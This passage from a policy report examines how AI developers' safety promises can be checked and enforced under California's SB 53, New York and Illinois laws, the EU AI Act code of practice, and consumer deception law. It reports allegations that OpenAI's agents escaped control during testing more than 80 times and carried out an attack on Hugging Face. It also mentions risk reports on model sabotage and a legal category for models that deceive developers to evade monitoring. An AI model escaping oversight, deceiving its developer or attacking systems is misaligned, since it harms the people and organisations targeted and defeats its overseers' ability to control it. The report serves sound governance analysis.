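Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators.

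### Whether checking raises compliance

Detecting violations does not necessarily prevent them, as China's missed Phase One targets showed. Snapshots, location checks and evaluators will improve compliance by a developer or government only if detection leads to consequences it wants to avoid, or if it did not realise it was breaking the commitment.

The arms control record leaves room for disagreement about how often those consequences follow. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government seldom acts on violations because it wants to protect the agreement and the negotiations around it. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says that binding, verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Both could be right, since a treaty can restrain the parties overall even if they overlook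 some breaches. METR's concern for its relations with developers resembles the US government's reluctance, because an evaluator that needs permission to return has a reason to be lenient.

The rule on separate ballast tanks in oil tankers is still the best evidence in this report that easier checking raised compliance. But the rule also changed what shipowners had to do, and port authorities could act against a ship that broke it, a power AI evaluators don't have.

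Some evidence suggests that outside review changes what developers disclose. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, then a revised version in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision (METR, 2026). OpenAI handed over more transcripts after METR noted what was missing. Neither case shows that a company tested its models more carefully or delayed a release because of outside review.

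To find out whether outside checks change compliance, evaluators would need to record how often a developer follows its own rules before and after the evaluators arrive. Published figures alone could mislead them. Suppose a company reports that it carried out 95 of 100 required tests when it actually carried out 80. With evaluators on site, it carries out 90, and they report 90. The published rate would fall by five points although the company's conduct had improved by ten. Evaluators could avoid this error by reconstructing the earlier period from internal records, but only if the company gave them access to its past decisions as well as its current models.

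## How a promise becomes enforceable law

An outside evaluator who finds that a developer has broken its own promise can publish the finding but cannot fine the company. A public authority can impose a fine if the law gives the promise some effect. Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU lets companies follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with binding rules. Authorities can also use older laws against deception if a company's public assurances were misleading.

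### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

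Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply if a large developer breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement about complying with it, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether skipping a required test on five models was one violation or five.

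New York and Illinois adapted the same model. New York's RAISE Act first set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the state later cut to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office within the state's financial regulator will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
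|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with most duties from January 2028 |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
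| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The main innovation in the Illinois law is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the company publishes a redacted summary, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the full report. Under the 2026 White House accord, by contrast, an auditor's findings don't have to be shared beyond the company's board.

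Without audits, California depends more on what companies and their staff disclose. SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators.

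### When a developer weakens its framework

SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve either one, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a cyberattack test before every release. If the developer releases an untested model on 1 March, it has broken its framework and could be fined. If it instead deletes the requirement on 28 February and releases the same model the next day, it has followed the framework then in force. It has until 30 March to publish the change. In the meantime, claiming that the old test still applied could be a materially false statement. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, so an attentive reader might notice that the cyberattack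 test was missing.

The law makes a framework binding only while the company leaves it in place. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it was already using a separate document to meet its legal duties. If that document never contained the promise, SB 53 did not even require the company to justify dropping it.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to test its models every three months can be fined for missing a test, while one that promises to test them "as appropriate" runs little risk of a fine. The public may still benefit, because a company that weakens its framework has to do so openly. But the attorney general cannot enforce a safeguard that every developer leaves out of its framework.

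### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because the Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

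A company can rely on the code to show compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The legal duty exists independently of the code, so a company that refuses to sign must still meet it and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their methods with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information.

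The code's signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

| | Full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance on safety | Can rely on the code | Can rely on the code | Must justify its own methods |
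| Showing compliance on copyright and transparency | Can rely on the code | Must justify its own methods | Must justify its own methods |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose these fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the $1 million for a single violation in California. Breaking the code is not automatically an infringement, because a signatory might have complied with the Act in another way, but the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

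If the Commission finds a serious risk and the developer offers to reduce it, the Act also lets the Commission make that offer legally binding by a formal decision. The developer could not then simply amend the commitment, the way it can amend a framework under SB 53.

Signatories also have less freedom to weaken their frameworks under the code than under California's SB 53. The code requires them to keep the framework at least at the state of the art, to record how and why they changed it, and to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. "State of the art" is open to argument, particularly if all the leading companies relax their safeguards together, but the AI Office can at least question a change. SB 53 gives no Californian official an express power to do that.

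Enforcement had been under way for only four months by early December 2026, so it is too soon to tell whether signing leads to better compliance. The safety index of July 2026 offers little support for the idea, since it graded Meta, which had refused to sign, above Mistral and xAI. The grades covered more than the code, but they suggest that a signature alone is weak evidence of a developer's safety practices.

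### Deceptive statements

Deception law applies to a promise only indirectly. An enforcement authority has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, but it does not have to show that the company owed anyone a particular safeguard.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used this approach with privacy policies. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the size of the 2019 penalty depended on the earlier order.

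According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the FTC opened an investigation into AI developers in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September and sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October. An Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. These documents would let it compare what the companies claimed with what they did. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

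On 14 October, eight states, including Arizona and Iowa, filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children. The lawsuits are mostly about harm to users but also mention cybersecurity incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

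California's case is closer to the promises in safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

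OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not establish whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate.

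California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. That is much less than the $1 million in SB 53, but there could be many more violations. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million.

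According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The category closest to the attack is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the behaviour must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have a separate duty to follow their published frameworks, so if OpenAI broke its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the attack was not a reportable incident. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers practices that break other statutes.

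Securities law offers investors similar protection. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. Those claims concerned what the firms' technology could do, not its safety. A developer that sold shares to the public would face greater legal risk, because investors could compare the safety claims in its prospectus with its internal records.

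Authorities have begun to apply deception law to AI safety promises, but no court appears to have ruled that a developer broke the law by failing to keep one. Even if California's nuisance claim succeeded, it would not establish that breaking a safety promise is unlawful, because the claim depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what the company promised.

Whether a promise can be enforced will depend largely on its wording. "We monitor every test continuously" is a statement of fact that internal records can disprove. "We are committed to safety" is so vague that a court may treat it as ordinary advertising. A promise about the future is even harder to enforce, because a company may have meant it sincerely and changed its mind later. Deception law also gives cautious companies a reason to publish less, since a company that makes no claims about its monitoring cannot mislead anyone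 about it. State laws that require developers to publish a framework partly offset this incentive.

A lawsuit can also make compliance easier to verify. OpenAI could decide which transcripts to give METR, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, so getting evidence this way may be slow.

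### Binding duties that governments postpone

Governments can postpone binding duties as well. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late.

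A company that prepared for the original date gained no advantage over a competitor that waited. The delay may also have permanent effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore escape duties that would have covered it under the old timetable.

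This is still a stronger commitment than most postponed promises in trade or AI policy, because the duties are already defined and will apply on the new dates unless EU lawmakers act again. A government that wants another delay has to win a vote, whereas an opponent of the WTO's services safeguard could block it just by withholding agreement.

Illinois also postponed its most demanding duties, but its ban on false statements starts a year earlier. During 2027, Illinois could therefore penalise a developer for lying about its compliance with a framework that the state does not yet require. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft of California's SB 53 would have introduced annual audits in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

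### Whether voluntary promises help or delay legislation

Voluntary promises might help bring about a law by showing what is practical, or they might persuade legislators that no law is necessary. To illustrate the second possibility with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a law would prevent harm worth 10 and cost 6 to pass and enforce, for a net gain of 4. If voluntary promises already prevented harm worth 5, the law would add only 5, less than its cost, so legislators would not pass it. That is a good result if companies keep their promises, because society gains 5 rather than 4. But if legislators overestimate the promises, and they actually prevent harm worth only 1, society is worse off by 3 than it would be with the law.

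The promises could also lower the law's cost, perhaps from 6 to 3, if companies have already tested the procedures and have less reason to oppose the bill. The law would then be worth passing even if the promises prevented harm worth 5.

California's experience mostly fits this more hopeful account. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 after objections from the technology industry. The next year he signed SB 53, a less ambitious bill by Wiener. Its findings state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The legislature could therefore turn an existing practice into a duty.

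But copying existing practice also made the law shallow in the sense that Downs and his colleagues used, because the leading developers had to change little to comply. During drafting, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Voluntary frameworks may have made such compromises easier to defend, but ordinary lobbying could explain them just as well.

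Illinois is the best evidence that a modest law need not block a stronger one. Nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois adopted much the same structure and added the audits California had dropped. Its bill won support from both parties, safety advocates and parts of the industry. Wiener has predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

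The case that promises delay law is stronger at the federal level, though still uncertain. Companies made their 2023 commitments to the White House as an interim measure before regulation. Three years later, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general was still urging Congress to regulate large models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The White House accord could add to the delay, but the Trump administration opposed new AI rules long before the companies signed it, so Congress might not have done more without it. The administration's task force is now considering mandatory incident reporting, after a series of incidents that the voluntary promises did not prevent.

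A federal rule could strengthen or weaken the state laws. California's SB 53 can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal guidance. A company that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would break California law, even if the guidance itself was voluntary. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state regulation of AI cannot by itself repeal a state law, but Congress could override the state laws. If Congress replaced them with the companies' existing promises and no means of enforcement, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.
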